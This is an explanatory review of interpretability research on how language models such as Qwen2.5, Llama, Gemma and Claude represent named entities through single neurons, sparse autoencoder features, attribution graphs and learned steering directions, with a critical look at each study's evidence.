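This ranking is weak evidence by itself, because every name, even an invented one, has some top-ranked neuron. The study also used only two prompts per entity, which makes the score erratic. With two values, the standard deviation is half the gap between them. A neuron with z-values of 20 and 24 scores 22²/2 = 242, while one with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores 3.01²/0.01, or about 906. The second neuron barely responds to the name but ranks higher because its two values are nearly equal. Among half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance.

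Coincidence probably doesn't explain most of the map, however. The researchers repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 names. A chance match between two values would often disappear when the weights change slightly.

The concentration in early layers is harder to interpret because the score itself favours those layers. The paper correctly points out that nothing in the architecture forces this concentration. But early activations depend mostly on the word itself, so those at "Trump" are nearly the same after "The origin of Donald" as after "The role of Donald". Later activations can depend more on whether the prompt is about his origin or his role. Because the score penalises variation between prompts, it will tend to select early neurons, even if later ones matter more for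 facts about Trump.

### Reversing a neuron

The stronger evidence comes from changing the neurons' activations. Yona and colleagues multiplied a candidate neuron's activation by a factor α throughout the text. A factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 silences the neuron, and a negative factor reverses its effect, so it subtracts what it would normally add. They scored recall relative to the model's normal performance, which they set to 1, and used its performance on unfamiliar names as the baseline.

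For Barack Obama, the top candidate was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. At a factor of −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. The model still completed prompts fluently. The researchers then ran the test on all 200 candidates and marked 131 as "trustworthy", meaning reversal substantially reduced recall for the matching entity without destabilising the model.

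This shows that the Obama neuron does more than become active when Obama comes up. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the neuron is necessary for recall, but multiplying by −3 doesn't establish that, because it changes the neuron's contribution four times as much as silencing it would.

Suppose four neurons each add one unit to the direction that later layers use to recognise Obama. Silencing one leaves three units, which may well be enough for normal recall. Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 instead cancels the other three units, so recall collapses. The Obama result is therefore compatible with a neuron that supplies only a quarter of the signal. To show that the model needs this neuron, one would have to test recall with its activation multiplied by 0.

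The choice of controls also matters. Trump is a fair control for Barack Obama, since both have been US president. But Michelle Obama shares Barack Obama's surname and many of the facts about him, and Joe Biden was his vice-president. If reversing the neuron also damaged recall about them, a comparison with Trump alone would miss it.

### Activating a neuron

The researchers also tried the opposite, which was to make the model answer a question about someone whose name wasn't there. The procedure had four steps:

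1. Replace the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. Set the activations at X to an average over many entities, so that the model has a generic entity to work with.
3. Activate the Obama neuron at the same position.
4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The activation test covered only the 131 entities that had passed the reversal test. Each entity had two questions, and the model could answer 109 of the 262 (41.6%) when the name was present. Activating the right neuron succeeded on 69 of those 109 questions (63.3%). Activating another entity's neuron succeeded on 2 (1.8%), as did using the generic entity alone.

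One neuron worked nearly as well as five. Of the 79 entities with at least one of these questions, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with the top five. By a separate criterion based on the probability of the answer, 74 of all 131 entities passed with a single neuron. That is 37% of the original 200, which is the better measure of how often a famous name has a neuron that passes both tests.

The strength of the activation was also tuned for each entity. The neuron's new value was

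m + α(v − m)

where m is its average activation over entities and v is its typical activation for the entity in question. At α = 1, the neuron behaves as it would if the name were there. The researchers tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. This gives the method nine chances, but luck alone can't account for the result. If each strength had a 1.8% chance of success, nine attempts would succeed at most 16% of the time.

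Tuning matters more for interpreting the result. In the example with four neurons, a single neuron at four times its usual strength would supply the whole signal. It would then pass both the activation test and the reversal test, although it normally supplies only a quarter of the signal. Adding the other neurons would help little, because the first would already have made up for their absence. Both results therefore support a causal role for the neuron, but neither shows that it is the only neuron with that role.

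The criterion for a correct answer also doesn't distinguish between two explanations. "Michelle" could become more likely because the model has looked up Obama's spouse, or because the neuron makes all words associated with Obama more likely. The paper acknowledges this risk. One check would be to ask where X was born and see whether "Michelle" becomes more likely there too.

### People, places and organisations

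The paper's appendix lists the top neuron for every entity and whether it passed the reversal test.

| Kind of entity | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 (54%) |
| Places | 82 | 56 (68%) |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Other, mostly films and series | 64 | 45 (70%) |

People did somewhat worse than places, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali were among the famous people who failed. The people also include gods and legendary characters, such as Thor, who passed, and King Arthur, who failed.

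The sample of organisations is too small and too odd to support any general claim. The European Union, the White House, the football club Atlético de Madrid and the band Oasis passed, while two other music groups, Nine Inch Nails and The Band, failed. None of the six is a company, so the best study of neurons for named entities contains no evidence about whether companies such as Apple, Toyota or OpenAI have their own neurons.

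The films *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven* all passed, but their titles are ordinary words. In a prompt like "The origin of Cars", nothing indicates that the film is meant, so the search may well have found a neuron for the word. Reversing that neuron would still damage recall about the film, since the model has to process the title before it can retrieve anything about the film.

Three neurons in the list came top for two names each:

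| Names | Neuron | Reversal test |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Layer 1, number 7,726 | Passed for both |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Layer 2, number 10,473 | Passed for both |
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Layer 2, number 17,460 | Passed for Troy only |

The 131 successes therefore involve 129 different neurons. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search recorded activations at the last token of the name. The simplest explanation is that these neurons, all in layers 1 and 2, respond to "Japan", "Madrid" and "Troy", whatever the full name refers to. The only other pair in the list that shares a final word, Mexico and New Mexico, has two different neurons.

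The Madrid neuron also shows that a neuron can pass the reversal test without being specific to one entity. Reversing it damages recall about both a city and a football club, yet it counts as specific to each. It might still have one main function by the standard of Cammarata's essay, but using it to make the model forget the club would also damage recall about the city.

Helen of Troy is a counterexample to the ranking. Her top-ranked neuron passes when tested on the city but fails when tested on her, so the most stable neuron for a name can matter much more for something else.

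### Aliases, spellings and languages

Yona and colleagues tested whether all the neurons simply detected a final word by repeating the search with altered names. If they did, a different spelling or language should lead to a different neuron. Most variants and misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared one, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts.

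These results are good evidence that at least some of the neurons respond to something more abstract than a string of letters. A search over half a million neurons is very unlikely to return the same one twice by chance. The forms of "Paris" in different scripts have no letters in common, and the FBI neuron can't depend on a shared final word because one of the names is an acronym.

The neurons could still be responding to several things. A neuron that fires for "Madrid" in every script might also fire for the football club, which would make it invariant across languages but not specific to the city. Similarly, a neuron that fires for every variant of Obama's name that keeps the surname might also fire for his wife's name. Testing "Michelle Obama" would show whether the neuron responds to the man or the surname, and testing a description such as "the 44th US president" would show whether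 it needs a name to fire.

The robustness tests also concentrate on three of the easiest possible names: one person, one agency and one city. Concept cells in the human brain did worse on a similar check, but the results are hard to compare because the human recordings covered every selective unit found, rather than a few easy examples.

### Other models

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 123 neurons passed the reversal test, only slightly fewer than in the original. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a neuron in a chat model. But the two models share nearly all their training, so the agreement doesn't show that other models work the same way.

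The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family:

| Model | Passed reversal test | Also passed activation test | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

The activation results in this table use up to five neurons per entity. In these four other models, altered forms of a name led to the same top neuron only 30–50% of the time. Their top neurons were also spread over more layers, often deeper ones, which suggests that the score's preference for early layers does not fully explain the pattern in Qwen. In OLMo, reversing a neuron affected the control entity too.

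Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, gave mixed results. The search found early neurons for all 200 names, but only 42 entities met the paper's strict conditions for the activation experiment. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in this model, so the researchers illustrated the effect with London and Paris instead. Because they chose this example for its clarity, it is a poor guide to how well the method usually works.

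One explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B stores entities in an unusually localised way. Another is that the researchers developed the method on Qwen2.5-7B, and searching for one neuron at one token suits the other models less well. A model that uses ten neurons to represent Obama could do so just as precisely and still fail a test that looks for a single neuron.

### The neurons between Dallas and Austin

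Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* what such a division of work can look like in Llama. They started with a task and looked for its circuit, meaning the neurons the model uses to solve it, rather than searching for a neuron for each name.

They first tested whether a small set of neurons could handle verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Their measure of success, faithfulness, compares three versions of the model:

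F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here, m measures how strongly a version of the model prefers the correct verb form. M is the full model. C keeps the real activations of the neurons in the circuit and replaces all other activations with their averages, while ∅ replaces every neuron's activation with its average. F is therefore 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than ∅.

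In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of the whole MLP block, after the output weights have combined the neurons. Circuits built from those outputs have to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons themselves.

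The researchers then asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the output, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. According to the machine-written descriptions, which can be wrong, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A model without a dedicated neuron for a city would probably represent it in roughly this way. The task can't show whether Llama also has a neuron for Dallas alone, because the answer would be the same for Houston. A question about the mayor of Dallas would be more informative.

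Changing the groups affected the output in sensible ways. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named capitals of other states. The top answer stayed the same only when they changed the "state" group.

The most effective single neuron the researchers studied is in layer 23 and, according to its description, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, so it doesn't represent an entity. They varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. A large effect on answers about Austin is therefore not enough to identify a neuron for Austin, because only tests on other capitals show that the neuron has the same effect on them.

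This is directly relevant to the reversal experiments. The layer 23 neuron could have been mistaken for an Austin neuron if the only evidence had been a question about Austin, with a question about Donald Trump as the control.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

Pushing an arbitrary neuron sometimes changes who a model says it is. Researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons on its own, once up and once down, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about one in 26, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

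The sweep measures only a neuron's effect on the output, which may not match what activates it, so these should not be treated as 34,220 neurons for characters. If a neuron promotes words to do with the sea, the model would probably answer "Who are you?" as a sailor, but it might answer "What's for dinner?" with fish. A persona that names a real person would be worth following up, but this would require checking that texts about that person activate the neuron and that the effect carries over to other questions.

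Such effects often don't carry over to other settings. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) tested four neurons from a published catalogue in conversations with a fictional character. The neuron labelled "Partner" made the model insert words such as "partner" but did not change how the character related to the other person. "Sleepy" brought in content about sleep, "Second Guesser" made the model echo the prompt or drop the role, and "Secret obsession" led to repetitive, incoherent text.

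A first-token test could miss failures like the "Partner" result. The neuron would have scored well if the correct answer had been "partner". Similarly, a neuron that promotes "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "president" would appear to encode several facts about Obama.

### What carries over from one question to another

*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish promoting associated words from answering the question. The experiment changed the activations of whole layers, not single neurons, so it doesn't test entity cells. Unlike the activation test, though, it measures how much of a name's effect is independent of the question.

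One of their examples concerns two software tools, SLIB and JDeveloper. The researchers replace "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in a question about who developed the tool and record how the activations at each token change halfway through the model. They then add this change to the activations for a question about SLIB's programming language and let the remaining layers run. The model should now respond as if that question were about JDeveloper. They check how closely the result matches what happens when they actually replace the name in that question.

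For each question, they track how strongly the model prefers the right kind of answer. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation and its programming language is Java. In the question about the developer, c₁ is the log-probability of "Oracle Corporation" minus that of "Java". In the question about the language, c₂ is the reverse. Replacing the name changes these by δc₁ and δc₂, which they split into two parts:

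s = (δc₁ + δc₂) / 2  
h = (δc₁ − δc₂) / 2

Suppose the new name shifts the developer question by 3 towards Oracle, so δc₁ = 3, and the language question by 1 towards Oracle, so δc₂ = −1. Then h = 2 and s = 1. The shared part, h, is a push towards "Oracle" that occurs for both questions. The selective part, s, moves each question towards its own answer. A neuron that only promotes words associated with an entity could produce a large h and s = 0.

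The transferred change removed 45% of the error from predicting no change in a small Qwen model and 49% in a small Llama model, but most of this reduction came from the shared part. The error in the selective part fell by 9% in the Qwen model and rose by 11% in the Llama model, and neither result was clearly different from zero. Larger versions did better on the same material, with a reduction of 50% for Qwen 7B. The results also depended on the input format. In Gemma 2B, the transferred change removed 22% of the overall error without the marker that normally opens the model's input, and 58–68% with it.

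So a model can respond to much of the information associated with a name without using it to answer the question. But Chen and colleagues found evidence that the later layers do use it for this to some extent. They recorded the change for neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X" and added the same change to both questions. This reduced the error in the selective part in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. Since the added change was the same, any difference in its effect must come from the questions. This fits the idea behind entity cells, in which an early neuron identifies who the text is about and later layers retrieve the fact.

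It also suggests that one neuron may leave out part of what a name contributes, because a neuron can only add multiples of one vector. Chen and colleagues tried 90 ways of reducing the change to a single vector, and the best removed between 13% and 48% of the error, depending on the model. Copying the change token by token removed between 47% and 70%. The comparison with entity cells is not exact, because Chen and colleagues added the vectors halfway through the model. Entity cells are near the start, so more layers follow that could fill in the rest.

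Predicting a shift between two known answers is also easier than producing the right one. When the models generated text freely after a transferred change, only 5–23% of their answers matched those they gave after a real change of name. The activation test for entity cells, which considers the five most likely first tokens, falls between these two tasks in difficulty. A success rate of 63.3% on that test therefore doesn't mean the model would answer 63.3% of the questions correctly in full.

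## Steering and tracing sparse autoencoder features

A neuron adds a vector learned in training, which may serve several purposes. An SAE feature's direction is meant to represent one concept, so changing the feature's strength should have fewer unrelated effects on the output than changing a neuron's. Researchers have tested this by setting features to unusual strengths and by tracing how features influence one another while a model answers a question.

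### Clamping

To clamp a feature is to hold it at a fixed strength whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues did this in Claude 3 Sonnet by repeating four steps at every token:

1. Encode the activations x to get the strength fᵢ(x) of each feature.
2. Split x into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error.
3. Replace the strength of one feature with a chosen value c, and decode again.
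4. Add the original error back and let the later layers run on the result.

Only one term of the reconstruction changes, so the procedure amounts to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The fourth step matters because an SAE leaves out part of the activations. Without it, a change in the output could come from the missing information, not from the feature.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount of a direction at every token, whereas clamping adds less where the feature is already active. Setting c to zero turns the feature off. When c is high, the two methods are nearly the same. For example, if c is ten times the feature's highest strength in the SAE's training data, clamping adds between nine and ten times that maximum, as long as the feature's strength on the text is within the observed range. The researchers give all strengths as multiples of this maximum and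 mostly used values between −10 and 10. A feature can be clamped to a negative value even though the encoder never produces one.

### The Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum

Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum activation. Setting a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

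In May 2024, the company then let the public try a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", giving the bridge's orange colour as the reason. Anthropic produced this behaviour by changing the model's activations, without changing its weights or adding instructions to the user's text.

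These answers are good evidence for the feature's label because the researchers chose the label from texts that activate the feature, then tested it on prompts that don't. The answers also contain details of this bridge, such as its toll and colour, which a feature for suspension bridges in general would be less likely to produce.

The altered model's answers are weaker evidence that the feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge alone. Anthropic calls the intervention "precise, surgical", which fairly describes the change inside the model, but the altered model mentioned the bridge in most answers. Measuring entanglement would require counting how often it also mentions Alcatraz, San Francisco or other bridges, compared with the normal model.

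### Why extreme strengths say little about normal use

Claude doesn't claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge when it reads an ordinary sentence about the bridge. The demonstration set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, a level no text produces, so it doesn't show what the feature does when Claude reads such a sentence.

One reason for the difference is that later neurons have thresholds. Suppose a neuron that responds to descriptions of the assistant's own body receives 0.1 for each unit of the bridge feature's strength, and fires only above 0.5. If the feature's natural maximum is 1, the neuron never receives more than 0.1 from it and stays off. At ten times the maximum, it receives 1 and fires. The threshold filters out faint interference in normal use, but an extreme clamp can exceed it and produce effects that the feature never has otherwise. Clamping also turns the feature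 on at every token, including the word "you" in a question about Claude, where it would normally be inactive.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature's activation beyond its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect that a single feature needs such high values because related features would normally be active with it. When a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, features for the word "bridge" and for landmarks are also active. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

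An attempt to recreate the demonstration in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used a feature for the Eiffel Tower whose highest observed strength was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it answered in gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. So no single strength worked for both prompts. Above 20, about four times the observed maximum, almost every answer was gibberish, which suggests that Claude's tolerance for ten times the maximum may be unusual.

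That attempt also tests the explanation that related features are missing. If that explanation were right, raising several Eiffel Tower features together should work much better than raising one, but it worked only slightly better. The attempt covered only one landmark in one model, and the added features may not have been the ones that are normally active alongside the first.

### Features for known and unknown names

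A feature can also affect answers about a person without representing that person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, to complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded all other entities.

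They then recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each name. Each feature received a separation score:

s = (share of known entities that fire it) − (share of unknown entities that fire it)

A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for players. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types to find ones that work for all four. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens. They then reversed the subtraction to look for features that fire on unknown names.

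Each search found a feature that worked across all four types. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in the smaller model levelled off around layer 9. The examples below show what activates each of that model's top two features.

| Type | Fires the known-entity feature | Fires the unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| Player | LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
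| City | San Francisco | Anthon |
| Film | *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| Song | "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

In the film and song examples, the real and altered titles end in the same word. A feature that detected only "Men" or "Submarine" would respond equally to both titles, so these features must depend on earlier words. The entity-cell study had a weaker control for names such as "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid".

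The search also could not have found a feature for one person. If there were 500 known players, a feature that fired only on Michael Jordan would have a separation score of 0.002 for players and zero for the other types. The known-entity feature fails the specificity test for any one person by design, since it fires for Jordan, San Francisco and a Beatles song. Someone who tested it only on basketball players might have concluded that it represents famous athletes.

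It is less certain whether the feature responds to names the model is familiar with or only to names that occur often in its training text. A model usually gets facts right about frequent names, so a feature for frequency would also separate the two groups well. The researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features fired more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often, but new titles are both unfamiliar and rare, so this doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

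### Causing refusals and invented facts

Gemma's chat version sometimes declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. To test whether the features cause this, Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and steered the features at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message.

Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types in the 2B model. It could also make the model refuse questions about famous people. The model normally gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but with the direction added, it responded that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces.

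Adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect, though it was slight on average. In the paper's example, the model without steering declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player. With steering, it described Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering here added a vector about twice as long as the activations themselves, so it has the same weakness as the bridge demonstration. A second intervention avoids this problem. The researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction d:

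W′ = W − (Wdᵀ)d

Here d is a row vector of length 1. The altered model refused far less often. This is stronger evidence that the direction matters in normal use, because the change only removes something the model would otherwise have added. The change may also remove parts of other features that overlap with d.

The features seem to work partly by controlling attention. When the model answers a question about a player, certain attention heads copy information from the player's name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity direction increased it. So when the model refuses to answer a question about LeBron James, it may still represent who he is but fail to retrieve the facts.

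If changing a unit reduces recall about a person, the unit may represent that person, or it may affect whether the model looks up facts about people in general. Testing the same change on a second person is enough to distinguish these explanations. Reversing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B left recall about Trump almost unchanged, so that neuron is not a general recognition signal.

### From single features to chains

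To trace how features for particular entities affect an answer, researchers need to know which of the active features matter. Templeton and colleagues estimated this for the sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Their estimate for each feature, its attribution, is

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g)

where g lists how quickly the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany changes with each activation. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and its direction points towards the right answer. The researchers compared this with the result of silencing each feature in turn. Silencing stays within a feature's normal range, because zero is its most common value.

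The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Three of the five are named places or organisations that the sentence doesn't mention. Most were not especially active; the California feature ranked 97th by strength and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Across this example and one other, the effect of silencing a feature correlated at 0.81 with its attribution but only 0.12 with its strength. Someone who looks only at the strongest features would therefore miss most of the ones that matter for the answer.

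When the question was about the team's biggest rival, silencing the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is expected if they represent the places, since the state doesn't matter for that question. However, the attributions don't show whether the Bryant feature activates the Lakers feature or both respond separately to the name.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute rather than rebuild activations at one point in the model. It had 30 million features spread over all layers. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" in which features act on other features, so researchers can calculate how much each feature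 contributes to the others it acts on.

The result is a graph with features as points and their effects on each other as arrows. The researchers remove the points and arrows that contribute little to the answer, then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar meanings. The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, which are taken as given from the original model, or the transcoder's errors, which appear as unlabelled points. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test its predictions by changing features in Claude itself.

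### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The first example is the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, a group of Dallas features activates a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate another group that makes the model say a capital. This group and the Texas group together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

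Lindsey and colleagues tested the chain by clamping one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the features for saying "Austin", but barely changed the group for saying a capital. The model then named capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the group for saying a capital and left the Texas group largely intact.

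A swap provided the best evidence for the middle step. The researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the sentence and recorded the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the California features only promoted words associated with the state, "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco" would have been at least as likely. The answer suggests that the later features combined "California" with "capital", as they had with "Texas". Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, but these needed stronger activation, perhaps because the later steps normally receive a state.

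These results show that the model represents Texas separately enough for researchers to replace it with California. They are weaker evidence about how it represents Dallas, because any other city in Texas would lead to the same answer, as with the Dallas neurons in Llama.

### Why an entity appears as a group

None of these diagrams has a single feature for Texas. The paper describes a group of features most fully in a medical example, where a patient's symptoms point to the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia, though the prompt doesn't name it. Some features in that group fire most strongly on the word "preeclampsia", some on its symptoms, and others on any discussion of the condition. The researchers grouped them because they all indicate that the model is representing the disorder.

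A group of features for a named entity could arise in the same way, with one feature for the name, one for the place and one for things associated with it. It could also arise because the transcoder has features in every layer, so the same entity may have a feature in several layers. A third possibility is feature splitting, since a dictionary of 30 million features can divide Texas as finely as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary divided San Francisco.

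If the Texas features repeat the same information in several layers, silencing one may do little, but the group could still be specific to Texas. If they cover different aspects of Texas, some will probably also respond to neighbouring states or to cowboys. The experiments change whole groups at a time, so they don't show how much any single feature contributes. Sorting the features by hand adds more uncertainty, because the sorter has to decide whether a feature for Texan politics belongs in the Texas group. However, Lindsey and colleagues finalised the labels and groups before they measured the effects of changing the features.

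The examples are also favourable. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that such a chain can exist, but doesn't establish that most questions about places work this way.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The same method shows how features for one person feed a general recognition signal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologised that it had no definitive record of Batkin. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

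According to the graphs, the model refuses by default. Features that fire on any question in the chat format feed into a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names also feed into this group, and they receive input from the parts of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names. With Jordan, a group of features related to him activates known-entity and known-answer features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments had found the general signal but had not traced it back to individual people, as these graphs do.

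The researchers tested parts of this account on four questions, including two that asked for a paper by a named researcher.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate known-entity and known-answer features | The model names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | The model sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
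| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | The model invents an answer instead of refusing |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress known-answer and known-entity features | The model eventually refuses instead of giving a wrong title |

The Batkin result shows most clearly that recognising a name is separate from identifying a particular person, such as Michael Jordan. When the recognition features are active but no features for an actual person are, the model answers without any information about the person, so it guesses a sport. The birthday invented for Wilson Brown has the same explanation. The recognition features therefore allow the model to answer, and the information about basketball must come from elsewhere, most likely from the Jordan group.

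One could test that last step by swapping the features for one person with those for another, as the researchers did with states. If the Jordan features represent Jordan, replacing them with features for Serena Williams should change the answer to tennis while the known-entity features stay active. However, a group of features that represented only "famous basketball player" or the Chicago Bulls would also produce the right answer for Jordan. Questions about his birthplace or his baseball career would help rule out these alternatives.

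The model wrongly attributed a famous paper to Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Several of the recognition features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, so the model apparently recognised his name without being able to recall a paper he had written. For Batson, a less well-known researcher, these features were inactive, and the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

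Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tracks this third kind of information in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. The feature fires on text about things that are undisclosed or under investigation. Just before the model answers a question, it tends to be more active if the answer will be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activation identifies the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

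Some tests on Claude did not match the predictions from the graph. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse to name Jordan's sport, whereas Gemma did refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. In general, the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal strengths, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Other features for Jordan may keep the answer available, or the transcoder may have missed some of what suppresses the refusal.

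### Directions learned from labelled prompts

Researchers who already know which entity they want can skip the dictionary and learn a direction from examples. The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

v = (average activations on prompts about the concept) − (average activations on other prompts)

Templeton and colleagues learned directions from examples for seven concepts for which steering with a feature had worked, in most cases using only one or two examples of each kind. The learned directions steered about as well as the features for two of the concepts and failed to steer usefully for the other five, though the researchers note that more examples might well have closed the gap. None of the seven concepts was a person, place or organisation.

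A later method uses far more examples. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a predictor at every layer to tell prompts with the concept from prompts without it. The predictor, a recursive feature machine, doesn't have to separate them with a straight line. It works in a loop:

1. Fit a function f that predicts each prompt's label from its similarity to the other prompts.
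2. Measure which changes to the activations would alter f most, and average the result over all n prompts: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ.
3. Recompute the similarities so that differences along the directions that matter in M count for more, and repeat.

The researchers take the main direction of M (its top eigenvector) as the concept's direction at that layer. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this direction to every token at every layer, whereas the bridge feature was clamped at only one layer. Steering at every layer makes the method powerful but less informative about where in the model the concept is.

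In February 2026 the team published a study in *Science* covering 512 concepts. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the concepts fall into five classes: fears, experts, moods, preferences for locations (such as Boston and Kuala Lumpur), and personas (such as the mathematician Ada Lovelace and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson). For a typical concept, the researchers used 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones.

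MIT News gives no success rates for the separate classes, so one can't tell whether the method works as well for people and places as for fears or moods. Success in the location and persona classes also shows only that researchers can make a model talk like a fan of a place or like a certain person, which is easier than isolating the model's representation of that place or person. The concept for Boston, for example, is being a fan of Boston. A model steered towards it should praise the city, but the direction used might combine enthusiasm, baseball and New England. Similarly, a model could sound like Tyson by talking like an excitable populariser of astronomy, and a listener might have trouble telling the result from Carl Sagan.

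UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the team's conclusion that models "know more than they express in responses". Learned directions have an advantage over SAE dictionaries for named entities because a borough too rare to get its own SAE feature may still be represented in the model. Anyone who can write 100 prompts about the borough can look for its direction.

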